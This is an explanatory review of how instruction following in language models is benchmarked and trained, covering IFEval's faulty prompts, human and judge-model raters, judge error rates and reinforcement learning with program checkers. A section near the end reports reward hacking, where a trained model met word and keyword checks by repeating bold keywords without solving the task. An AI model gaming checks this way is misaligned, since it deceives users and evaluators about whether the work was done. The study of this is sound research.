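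*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) judges whether a benchmark is saturated by comparing the spread among the top models with the uncertainty in their scores. If the scores in Alibaba Cloud's table are prompt-level, each has a margin of error of about ±2 percentage points. The 3.9-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, about 21 prompts, is then probably too large to be due to chance alone, but the order of the four models between them means very little. On IFBench, the same six models span 18.5 points.

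Differences in method make even the larger gap doubtful. Alibaba Cloud gives one IFEval score per model without stating which of the four accuracies it is, and GPT-4's four scores in 2023 differed by up to 8.5 points. Evaluators also disagree about which text to check. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a set-up that applies the tests to a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, so an answer without commas could fail a no-comma instruction because the reasoning contains one. The paper's own scores cover only the final answer, and it warns against comparing them with scores from the other set-up.

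IFEval therefore no longer ranks leading models reliably, though it still separates them from weaker ones. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports prompt-level strict accuracies of 95.9% for GPT-5, 61.6% for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 58.0% for Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. Qwen uses IFBench to report instruction following for its later Qwen3.8 27B model.

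The remaining differences come largely from certain kinds of constraint. Dong and colleagues also ran six models on IFEval's prompts and close variants of them. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 both scored 99.5% when the prompt required a title. GPT-5 scored 97.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 70.3% when the prompt set how many times a letter should appear, and they scored 97.7% and 75.6% when it limited the number of sentences. A higher IFEval score may therefore mostly reflect better counting.

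### Faulty prompts and checkers

Some correct answers fail because the test is wrong. Dong and colleagues found faults in 49 of the 541 prompts, using manual review and reports from other users. Of these, 29 ask for all capitals or all lower case without specifying English, which the checker requires. This fault is probably harmless in most cases, because models tend to reply in the language of the request.

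The other 20 are more serious:

- Six prompts contain constraints that can't all be met. One tells the model to repeat a request that contains a comma and also to avoid commas.
- In five, the text contradicts the checker's settings. One prompt asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but the checker requires fewer than six, so a model that complies will fail.
- Four ask for two responses without saying that they must differ, which the checker requires.
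- Three demand an answer entirely in one language. One of them wants a joke only in Swahili that includes the English words "thursday" and "amalgamation".
- One asks for at least five sections where the checker accepts exactly five.
- One asks for exactly six asterisks and then shows seven.

The team also repaired a checker that could count only the letters a to z and so could not check a prompt asking for at least four "#" signs. In most other cases, they changed the prompt to fit the checker. For example, the prompt about the letter "o" now asks for fewer than six. Changing the prompts makes the test consistent but not more realistic.

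Zhou and colleagues filtered out illogical prompts and checked the rest by hand, but missed these errors. Their rephrasing step may have introduced some of them, since their original wording for the capital-letter constraint does include "in English".

Twenty serious faults mattered little when GPT-4 failed 125 prompts, but a model with a prompt-level accuracy of 94.8% fails only about 28, so the faults could account for many of its failures. They can't account for all of them, because GPT-5 still failed about 22 prompts in the corrected version.

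### What the checks leave out

IFEval deliberately omits soft constraints, such as a neutral tone. Its programs also don't check whether the model did the task. One prompt in IFEval asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires fewer than 487 words. The sample answer names John Gamgee, London and 1876, and passes because it is short. An answer of the same length with the wrong builder, city and year would pass too. Dong and colleagues defend this design by arguing that a model must meet the constraints to follow the whole prompt. That is reasonable for diagnosing one kind of failure, but a model that scores 95% followed the full request at most 95% of the time.

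A checker can favour the worse of two answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined suspicious labels in several benchmarks and found cases where the answer marked as correct met a surface constraint but the rejected answer served the purpose of the prompt better. Format checkers caused some of these errors. The study doesn't show how common they are in IFEval, but a program that checks only the format has no way to avoid them.

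The constraints are also a poor sample of what people ask for. Zhou and colleagues combined them with requests at random, which produced prompts few people would write, such as a request for the name of an ice rink's builder with a limit of 487 words. They planned to make later prompts more realistic. Other researchers have since started from real requests. Dong and colleagues describe RealInstruct, which has 302 requests taken from ShareGPT conversations, and WildIFEval, which has about 12,000 from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. WildIFEval divides each request into its separate constraints, but it uses a judge model to decide whether an answer meets them.

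## How is compliance judged when no program can check it?

A person or a judge model has to read a response to decide whether it meets a soft constraint, such as a friendly tone. Lou and colleagues use the term "human-centric" for evaluation that starts from users' own requests and measures how well the answers suit those users.

### Human raters

In an acceptance rating, a person reads an instruction and an answer and decides whether the answer is acceptable. A model's acceptance rate is the percentage of its answers judged acceptable. In a pairwise comparison, the person reads answers from two models and picks the one that better satisfies the instruction. This can reveal small differences between two good answers, but it sets no minimum standard, so if the instruction is to write a limerick and both models write sonnets, the person still picks one of the sonnets.

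Lou and colleagues consider human evaluation more accurate than automatic scores because people notice conditions that the instruction only implies. But it is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, so most researchers use it on a small part of their test data. Raters also disagree with each other. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) cite rater agreement of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two earlier collections of paired answers, where random choices would agree 50% of the time. In one of their examples, neither answer is clearly better, and the recorded preference may reflect only a taste for longer text. For their own collection, they kept only pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't, and experts agreed 94% of the time.

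Agreement on single constraints needs a correction for chance. If 85% of constraints are met, two people who each say "yes" at random 85% of the time will agree on 74.5% of them. Cohen's kappa subtracts this expected agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}$$

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports a multi-rater kappa of 0.88 for three annotators. In *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of college students checked each answer and reached 0.67 in the first round, before an inspector settled the disagreements. People therefore agree fairly well on whether an answer meets a stated condition, but not well enough to treat one person's verdict as the truth.

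Scale AI's *Instruction Following* leaderboard shows how much work a careful human evaluation takes. More than 40 annotators wrote over 2,500 prompts without help from language models or public sources, and reviewers cut these to 1,054. Scale AI kept the prompts private because it considered open benchmarks prone to overfitting. Three people rated each pair of responses, answering 12 yes-or-no questions about each response and then giving a preference on a seven-point scale. Each model was compared with every other model at least 50 times. For the 19 models on the final list, this required at least 8,550 comparisons and 25,650 sets of ratings.

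Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025 without giving a reason. OpenAI's o1 was first with 92.0 ± 1.6 and DeepSeek R1 second with 87.8 ± 1.9. The next six models scored between 84.2 and 86.6 with overlapping margins, so their order was uncertain even after this much rating. Keeping the prompts private prevents developers from training on them, but it also means outsiders can't check the ratings.

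### Judge models and long answers

A judge model can do the same two jobs for far less money. In AlpacaEval, the judge reads a request and two responses, one from the model under test and one from a fixed reference model, and picks the better response. The score is the tested model's win rate. In MT-Bench, each question has a follow-up, and the judge can either compare two answers or score a single answer from 1 to 10.

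Lou and colleagues report that GPT-4, when used as a judge, is biased toward longer texts and texts with more varied words. A developer could therefore raise a model's win rate just by training it to write longer answers.

AlpacaEval's developers later added a correction for length. They fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices from which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is and how much longer one answer is than the other. Leaving out the term for difficulty, the prediction has this form:

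$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(m+b\,d)$$

Here m is the difference between the two models, d is the difference in length, and b is how strongly length sways the judge. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, as in the reward model's loss. The corrected score is the predicted win rate with d set to zero. If m is 0.2 and length contributes 0.6, the uncorrected win rate is 69% and the corrected one is 55%.

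This correction removes the average advantage of length, but the judge still doesn't have to check what the user asked for. If the user sets a limit of 50 words and an answer has 80, the correction doesn't mark that answer as a failure. It can also penalise a model whose answers are longer because they contain more of what the user needs.

### Following the instruction or reading well

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar to find out whether judges prefer the answer that follows the instruction or the one that reads better. It has 419 pairs of answers. The team took 100 from existing preference data, after removing or repairing pairs without a clear winner, and designed the other 319 to mislead judges.

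The largest group of misleading pairs uses neighbouring instructions. For the instruction "List three uses for old coffee grounds", a similar instruction in the same dataset might ask how to brew better coffee. The team would pair a weak model's plain answer to the coffee-grounds question with a stronger source's polished answer to the brewing question. The judge is shown both as answers to the coffee-grounds question and should choose the plain one.

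These are the results for GPT-4 with four different judging prompts. The misleading column is an average over four kinds of pair, and the last column gives the share of misleading pairs for which the verdict stayed the same when the two answers changed places:

| Judging prompt | Ordinary pairs correct | Misleading pairs correct | Same verdict after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a preference | 93.5% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
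| With written rules | 95.5% | 80.8% | 91.0% |
| With rules, and reasoning in both orders | 94.0% | 80.3% | 96.8% |
| With rules, criteria and a reference answer written by GPT-4 | 96.0% | 82.8% | 88.2% |

One of the rules was to put honest execution of the instruction first. The rules improved the judge's results by almost 8 points, so part of the problem was that the plain prompt didn't specify what to look for. Making GPT-4 compare the answers in both orders made it more consistent but no more accurate, because a judge can make the same mistake in both orders.

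Weaker judges, including ones based on ChatGPT, did worse than chance on the misleading pairs. This result is less alarming than it sounds because Zeng and colleagues had first run ChatGPT-based judges on the candidate pairs and discarded those the judges mostly got right, so the test selects for ChatGPT's mistakes. The GPT-4 results are better evidence, but they date from 2023, and Wen and colleagues found in 2026 that newer judges were close to saturating LLMBar.

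### From one score to a list of questions

A single preference or score doesn't show which part of an instruction the model missed. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, split 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. Researchers call such a list a rubric. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from different customers, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. Imagine an answer in which one review has two sentences and the summary has three, with everything else in order:

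| Question, shortened | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Does the text include hotel reviews? | Yes |
| Are there exactly ten, from ten customers? | Yes |
| Is each review one sentence long? | No |
| Are five positive and five negative? | Yes |
| Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and the number? | Yes |
| Is there a summary after the reviews? | Yes |
| Does the summary have two sentences? | No |
| Does it capture the overall sentiment and main points? | Yes |

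The answer gets 6 out of 8, or 75%. One overlong review is enough for a "no" because Qin and colleagues require every criterion to be met exactly. Their score for a whole benchmark, the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, is the share of all questions that get a "yes". IFEval's constraint-level accuracy is calculated the same way, but here a person or a judge model answers the questions.

Some of the questions also cover the task itself, which IFEval's programs do not check. An answer with ten correctly numbered one-sentence restaurant reviews would lose points on these questions. But the score is an average, so a summary that misrepresents the reviews loses no more points than one with an extra sentence.

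Qin and colleagues had three experts rate answers from five models, first with a single score from 1 to 5 and then with the yes-or-no questions. The experts agreed more when they used the questions, especially on the harder instructions. The order may have helped a little, because they had already read every answer once before they reached the questions. Splitting an instruction into questions also doesn't make a vague word precise. One of the easier instructions asks for a questionnaire that is "helpful" to hotel guests, and the researchers admit that people have trouble agreeing on what that means.

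The experts were the most accurate judges and the most expensive. Crowdworkers were less accurate. GPT-4 did well at low cost, particularly when it received the questions over several turns of a conversation.

### Constraints that build on each other

FollowBench, from Jiang and colleagues, starts with a simple request and adds one constraint at each of five levels. At level 1, a user might ask for a book recommendation in a warm tone. Level 2 could add that the book must be about the sea, level 3 that the reader is twelve, level 4 that the answer must stay under 60 words, and level 5 that it must end with a question. Because the task stays the same, an evaluator can see the level at which a model begins to fail. This doesn't fully isolate the effect of the number of constraints, because the constraint added at level 4, for example, may be difficult by itself.

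Smaller open models still fail about half the time. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* reports that Qwen2.5-7B met all the constraints in 50.9% of FollowBench instructions and Llama 3.1 8B in 51.5%, before the extra training the paper proposes.

At every FollowBench level, the model has to meet all the listed constraints at once. ComplexBench includes constraints that depend on each other, such as chains and selections. In a chain, the model does one task and uses the result in the next. In a selection, a condition decides which task the model should do, as in "if the review is negative, write an apology; otherwise write a thank-you note". ComplexBench scores answers using both yes-or-no questions for a judge model and rules that a program can apply. If an answer fails a step that later questions depend on, those questions count as failed too.

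Judges can disagree about whether a response meets constraints on a part it left out. In one item from the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, who took their instructions from ComplexBench and InFoBench, the user describes a violent video game and asks for a rating, followed by an explanation of at most 50 characters with no emotional attitude. The model replies only "R-rated". A literal judge could pass both constraints, since a missing explanation has fewer than 50 characters and no emotion, and score the response 4 out of 5. The human annotators marked both as failed and gave it 2 out of 5. Their reading is sensible, but it penalizes the model three times for one omission. A comparison between models can therefore depend on how many questions the benchmark includes about the part that a model left out.

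### How often judge models are wrong

Benchmark developers usually test their judge before relying on it, and the result depends a lot on how hard the test is. *SEQUOR* (2026) paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had models write one answer that met each constraint and one that deliberately broke it. It concluded that judges can reliably tell whether an answer complies, but deliberate violations are probably easier to spot than accidental near misses. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) used 250 ordinary responses instead. On semantic, business and legal constraints, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with one of two experts was 0.82, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94.

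Wen and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They collected 6,011 answers to 842 instructions and had people check every constraint that a program couldn't. They then ranked one answer above another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more, which avoids having to decide whether tone matters more than length. The judges checked the constraints one at a time, and the researchers ranked the answers by the share that each judge accepted:

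| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints broken | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |

F1 is high only if a judge finds most cases of a given kind and is usually right when it reports one. The Kendall correlation is 1 if the judge puts every pair of answers in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. Without ties, 0.609 would mean that the judge put about 80% of pairs in the right order. The judges are nearly as good as people at recognising constraints that an answer meets, but much worse at finding constraints that it breaks.

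Judges did better on numbers and formats than on other constraints. They did worst, and fell furthest behind people, on style and on what Wen and colleagues call situation constraints, which concern things like the audience or the role the model should play. This limits the judges' usefulness, because programs can already check numbers and formats. Chains and selections were harder to judge than constraints that apply together, and answers from stronger models were harder to rank than answers from weaker ones.

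The results support using separate criteria. When judges compared whole answers without a list of constraints, GPT-5 mini's correlation fell from 0.519 to 0.456 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.395 to 0.288. Reward models trained to score whole answers stayed below 0.21. A majority vote over five verdicts raised GLM-4.6's constraint-by-constraint result from 0.422 to 0.484, and more votes did not improve it further.

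A judge can be accurate overall and still miss broken constraints. Of the 653 constraints that Lee and colleagues labelled, 555 were met, 65 broken and 33 partly met, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. The tested judges scored between 77.0% and 85.8%, and only 3 of the 11 set-ups beat 85.0%. They still had some use because they found some failures, while a judge that always answers "yes" finds none. They did worst on partly met constraints, which they usually marked as fully met.

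The verdicts also changed from run to run. Over five runs with random sampling, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its verdict on 2.9% of constraints, GPT-5.2 with reasoning on 14.7% and the small Llama 3.2 3B on 35.4%. Reasoning gave a better balance of accuracy across the three labels in all four models that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it, but it made the verdicts of three of them less consistent between runs.

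### What judge error does to a score

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) shows how judging errors affect a benchmark. The benchmark asks models to write documents in which each constraint applies to a particular section. People checked 305 pairs of a constraint and a response and passed 227. Gemma 4 31B, acting as judge, passed 292 when given the original request and the whole document, and 266 when given only the relevant passage and a short description of the section.

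| Judge's input | Met constraints accepted | Broken constraints accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 224 of 227 | 68 of 78 |
| Relevant passage | 221 of 227 | 45 of 78 |

Goldstein and colleagues conclude that a judge's errors on long documents come mostly from failing to find the right passage, rather than from misjudging it. Their figures support only part of this. Giving Gemma the right passage corrected about a third of its wrong acceptances, but it still accepted more than half of the broken constraints. With Qwen2.5-32B, the shorter input cut wrong acceptances from 74 to 29 but raised wrong rejections from 22 to 96, so it also made that judge much stricter.

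Suppose a model meets a share p of its constraints, and the judge accepts a share a of those it meets and a share e of those it breaks. The score the benchmark reports is:

$$\text{reported score}=a\,p+e\,(1-p)$$

With the error rates from the table, two models that really meet 80% and 90% of their constraints would get these scores:

| True share met | Judge sees whole document | Judge sees relevant passage |
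|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96.4% | 89.4% |
| 90% | 97.5% | 93.4% |

A real difference of 10 points shrinks to 4, or to about 1 if the judge reads the whole document. These rates are illustrative, because the researchers chose the 305 pairs partly by an earlier judge's verdicts, and ordinary answers would contain a different mix. But in general, a judge that misses violations inflates scores and makes models look more alike, so a benchmark can seem saturated while models still break many constraints.

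If a judge makes the same errors with every model, the models' ranking stays the same and a large enough test can still detect the difference between them, but if its errors depend on the model, the ranking can change. Lee and colleagues raise this possibility for Qwen3.5-4B, whose accuracy as a judge was surprisingly good for its size. The answers it judged came from another Qwen model, and earlier research suggests that judges favour text resembling their own.

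Wrong rejections matter most when a long list of constraints is scored all or nothing. *EIFBENCH* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to check an average of 74 constraints per item, spread over about eight instructions. If GPT-4o wrongly rejected met constraints as often as Gemma did with the relevant passage, and its errors were independent, a flawless answer would pass every check for one instruction about 79% of the time and all 74 checks for the item about 14% of the time.

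## Does rewarding models for passing checks teach them to follow new instructions?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers a prompt, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that pass. RLVR doesn't need human rankings or a reward model fitted to them. Developers use it heavily for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a result or run the code. It also suits hard constraints, because a program can check those too.

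Passing the training checks is useful only if the skill carries over to new instructions. A model trained on word limits and bullet points should also follow a constraint its developers never thought of, and ideally a request for a friendlier tone.

### One training step

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, describe a version of RLVR for constraints. Each training step works as follows:

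1. A program takes a request from a public instruction-tuning dataset and attaches one or more constraints. A list of conflicts keeps it from combining constraints that contradict each other.
2. The model writes a group of 16 answers.
3. Checkers test every answer against every constraint, and the program adds up the rewards.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the better answers in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely.

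The reward for an answer to a prompt with n constraints is:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

Here v is the result of the check, and the multiplier m and weight w let developers count some constraints more than others. If every v is 1 or 0 and every m and w is 1, the reward is the number of constraints met.

The algorithm in the last step is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. InstructGPT's algorithm, PPO, trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. The advantage of answer j in a group of G answers is:

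$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the prompt is "Write a notice about a lost cat in at most 40 words, without commas, using the word *reward* twice", and the model writes four answers. They meet 3, 2, 2 and 1 of the constraints. The mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantage of the first answer is (3 − 2) / 0.71, or 1.41. The last column shows the advantages if the reward is 1 for meeting all three constraints and 0 otherwise:

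| Answer | Constraints met | Advantage, rewards added up | Advantage, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 1 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

With summed rewards, training raises the probability of A, lowers that of D and leaves those of B and C unchanged. With the all-or-nothing reward, it lowers the probabilities of B, C and D equally. If no answer meets all three constraints, the all-or-nothing rewards and their advantages are all 0, so the model learns nothing from the prompt.

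This procedure can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives already. To estimate the room for improvement, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, had two models answer each IFEval prompt 64 times. The share of prompts with at least one fully compliant answer was over 20 percentage points higher than with a single try, so the models could comply with many prompts but did not do so reliably.

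### Having a model write the checkers

Every new type of constraint needs a program to check it, and writing these programs by hand is slow. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, had a language model write them. Their method, AutoIF, starts from a small set of handwritten constraints, which the model rewrites into many new ones. For each constraint, the model then writes several checkers and several test cases, each a sample answer with the expected verdict.

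AutoIF keeps a checker only if it runs and gets more than half of the test cases right, and keeps a test case only if more than half of the checkers agree with it. The model also translates each checker back into ordinary language. If a separate inference model classifies this description as contradicting the original constraint, AutoIF discards the constraint. It then attaches the remaining constraints to real user requests and has the model rate each combination from 1 to 10 to filter out incompatible pairs, such as "write a news article" and "answer in two words".

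The same model writes the checkers and the tests, so the two can share a mistake. A checker for "at most three sentences" might count full stops and wrongly reject an answer that mentions "Dr. Lee", and the tests will miss this error if none of them includes an abbreviation. The filters helped only a little. A Qwen2-7B model trained on the filtered data passed 46.6% of IFEval prompts under loose checking, and removing all the filters lowered the score by 2.2 points, or about 12 prompts. Using GPT-4 instead of Qwen2-72B to write the data raised the score to 59.5%, but GPT-4 wrote the training answers as well as the checkers, so better checkers may not explain the whole gain.

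AutoIF used its checkers to select examples for instruction tuning and preference pairs for DPO. Peng and colleagues used model-written checkers directly as rewards. They limited the checkers to length, format and keywords, and found almost no errors when they read the code.

### Fifty-eight unfamiliar constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models did well on IFEval because their developers had trained them on its 25 types of constraint. To test this, they built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. They wrote the constraints by hand, partly from suggestions by people who use language models. For example, a response may have to mention at least a given number of different people, include an exact number of numerals, or contain two statements for every question. The requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and people checked that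 each constraint made sense for its request.

Scores on IFBench are much lower. These are results that Zhang, Yao and colleagues report for the share of prompts with every constraint met:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.3 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.1 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 | 26.2 |

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, learning its particular constraints instead of a general skill. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores is weak evidence for this because the team also chose IFBench's constraints to be difficult. Keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions would be harder than using four bullet points even for a model that had practised neither. Difficulty clearly affects scores within IFBench. Before extra training, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model met 45.3% of IFBench's counting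 constraints but 7.0% of its constraints on words, although both kinds were new.

The leading models have since improved a lot on IFBench. In Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 table, six of them scored between 58.0 and 76.5. These scores no longer measure how well models handle unfamiliar constraints, because IFBench has been public since 2025 and developers can train on similar constraints.

### What training on other constraints achieved

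A better test is to train a model on known constraints and measure the change on different ones. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 further constraints for training, called IFTrain, which overlap with neither IFEval nor IFBench. They combined these with IFEval's constraints and trained the Tülu 3 model, which had already been through instruction tuning and DPO:

| Constraints | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
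| **IFEval, all** | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| Length | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| Keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| Letter case | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| Format | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| **IFBench, all** | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 |

The paper's introduction gives 45.9 for the trained model on IFBench, while its results tables give 44.6. With either figure, the model improved substantially on constraints absent from its training. However, the team designed IFTrain to teach skills that models lacked, such as copying part of the prompt, counting and formatting, and many IFBench constraints depend on the same skills. The result shows that practice with one copying or formatting task helps with another, but it is weaker evidence that training helps with constraints that need a skill no training constraint covers.

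The team also varied the training data, mostly with the same Tülu model:

- **Constraints per prompt.** Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on up to three, although IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.
- **Familiar constraints.** Adding more of IFEval's types to IFTrain raised the IFEval score but had little effect on IFBench.
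- **Ranges of numbers.** Many constraints contain a number, such as a maximum number of sentences. A model trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested with limits of 1 to 20 did worse than one trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as training on the test range itself, and often better.
- **Missing categories.** Leaving out all length constraints or all keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most. Leaving out letter case or format made almost no difference.

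The experiment with number ranges is the best evidence of narrow learning. The model applied what it had learned less well to numbers outside its training range, whereas a person who can keep to 30 sentences also understands a limit of 10.

Before this training, the model already met 94.2% of IFEval's format constraints, compared with 68.6% of its length constraints, so it had little left to learn about formats. The results for missing categories are therefore weak evidence that it learned about formats from practising other constraints.

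Models followed new instructions better when they learned to reason during training. Pyatkin and colleagues applied RLVR to pretrained models without any instruction tuning, using a prompt that asks for reasoning before the answer. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54.1 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 for the Tülu model built on it, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 53.7, versus 45.9 for its instruction-tuned version. Fu and colleagues had found that training models to reason about mathematics made them miss more constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded models for meeting the constraints, which may be why reasoning helped. But the trained Qwen model scored only 15.3 on school mathematics problems because it had no other training after pretraining, so these models are not usable assistants.

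### Rewards or preference pairs

Checkers can also produce pairs for DPO, in which a compliant answer is preferred to a non-compliant one. Pyatkin and colleagues compared the two methods on the same prompts. To build the pairs, they had five models answer prompts with up to five constraints. The best model, Qwen-72B, met every constraint in only 26% of its answers. Of the fully compliant answers, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and 2% to prompts with five, so DPO had few good answers to learn from on the hard prompts.

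| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| + DPO on checked pairs | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| + GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| After instruction tuning and ordinary DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| + DPO on checked pairs | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| + GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO was clearly better on IFEval, by 9 to 10 points. On IFBench, it led by 3.4 points (about ten prompts) with one starting model and 1.3 points (about four prompts) with the other, too little to show that it generalises better to new constraints. The choice of training constraints seems to matter more, since another GRPO run from the second starting model produced the 44.6 reported above.

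### When a model meets the constraint but fails the task

A checker that counts words doesn't test whether they answer the question, so a model can earn full reward without doing the task. This is called reward hacking or over-optimisation. Pyatkin and colleagues gave one of their trained models a problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and in the same prompt asked for at least 972 words, certain keywords and six highlighted sections. The model replied by repeating the keywords in bold type.

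The training also made the model worse at ordinary requests. The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval, which uses a judge model, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after training. Pyatkin and colleagues call the harm to other abilities slight. That fits the small changes in mathematics and exam questions, but not the AlpacaEval score, which fell by more than a third.

The team also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts, showing it the prompts without their constraints. It rated the answers from before the training higher. This comparison is weaker evidence because some constraints make any answer worse. A tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word will be a poor recipe however well the model balances the two demands.

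To fix this, the team added a reward model of the kind used in RLHF. An answer that passed at least one check gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7, roughly the model's average score, and lost 0.5 points if it didn't.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checkers and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

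Adding a reward model restored most of the AlpacaEval score but lost about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. This may be because the model can get a higher reward by breaking a constraint. If each constraint is worth 1 point, an answer that meets two constraints and scores well with the reward model gets 3, while one that meets three but scores poorly gets 2.5. Shorter training may also explain part of the difference, since the run with the reward model lasted 1,100 steps, compared with 2,000 in a typical run.

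### Checking soft constraints too

Peng and colleagues took another approach, VerIF, in which programs check the hard constraints and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, checks the soft ones. Each answer gets 1 or 0 for the hard constraints as a set and 1 or 0 for the soft ones, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

The 22,000 training instructions came from existing answers. A model listed constraints that each answer already met, such as its style, and a script added a length limit based on the answer's length. Every instruction therefore has at least one answer that should satisfy it, which avoids most contradictions. The instructions have 6.2 constraints on average, and about 78% of the constraints are soft.

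Training a Tülu 3 model that had only had instruction tuning gave these results. CFBench is a set of Chinese prompts with many kinds of constraint, which a judge model scores against checklists:

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Programs for hard constraints, QwQ for soft ones | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| QwQ for all constraints | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| QwQ for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 73.0 |
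| Programs for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| Programs for hard constraints, Qwen2.5-72B for soft ones | 76.9 | 71.0 |

Peng and colleagues write that removing either part of the reward makes the model worse. That holds for IFEval, but the CFBench score was a point higher without the programs, so the programs evidently add little there. The quality of the judge mattered on IFEval, where replacing QwQ with the larger but non-reasoning Qwen2.5-72B lowered the score by 7.6 points. But calculating the rewards with QwQ took about 80% of the time in each training step, so the team trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on QwQ's verdicts. The smaller judge needed one graphics processor instead of eight, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

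VerIF did not cause a collapse on AlpacaEval. The Tülu model's score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, and a small reasoning model's score fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. The rise doesn't prove that the judge prevents over-optimisation, because this Tülu model had not yet been through preference training and had far more room to improve than the one Pyatkin and colleagues used.

People can also write the criteria. AdvancedIF, from 2025, has 1,645 prompts, each with a rubric of about 6 to 10 criteria written by experts. Its creators also used rubrics as rewards in training, and Goldstein and colleagues report that models trained this way also improved on other instruction-following benchmarks. Expert rubrics can cover both the task and its constraints, but they are expensive, and AdvancedIF's creators did not release their training data or the model that checks the criteria.

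### Learning from failed answers

The all-or-nothing reward wastes many answers, but Zhang, Yao and colleagues object that an average gives the same score to quite different failures. Their method, Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), keeps the all-or-nothing reward and changes the instruction. Suppose an answer to the request for a lost-cat notice meets the word limit and uses *reward* twice, but contains a comma. HiR records it as a failure, then deletes "without commas" from the request and records the same answer as a success under the shorter instruction.

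The model therefore learns that the same text is wrong for one instruction and right for another. A model that ignores the instruction can't get both cases right, so this addresses the shortcut that worried Lou and colleagues. For each prompt, HiR generates six answers and replays two failures. Early in training it favours answers the model was uncertain about, and later it favours those that met more of the constraints.

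These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 26.2 | 61.5 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 76.2 | 31.1 | 62.3 |
| Average reward | 77.3 | 31.6 | 63.4 |
| HiR, failures chosen at random | 79.5 | 33.7 | 66.2 |
| HiR, failures chosen by the rule | 81.0 | 35.8 | 65.1 |

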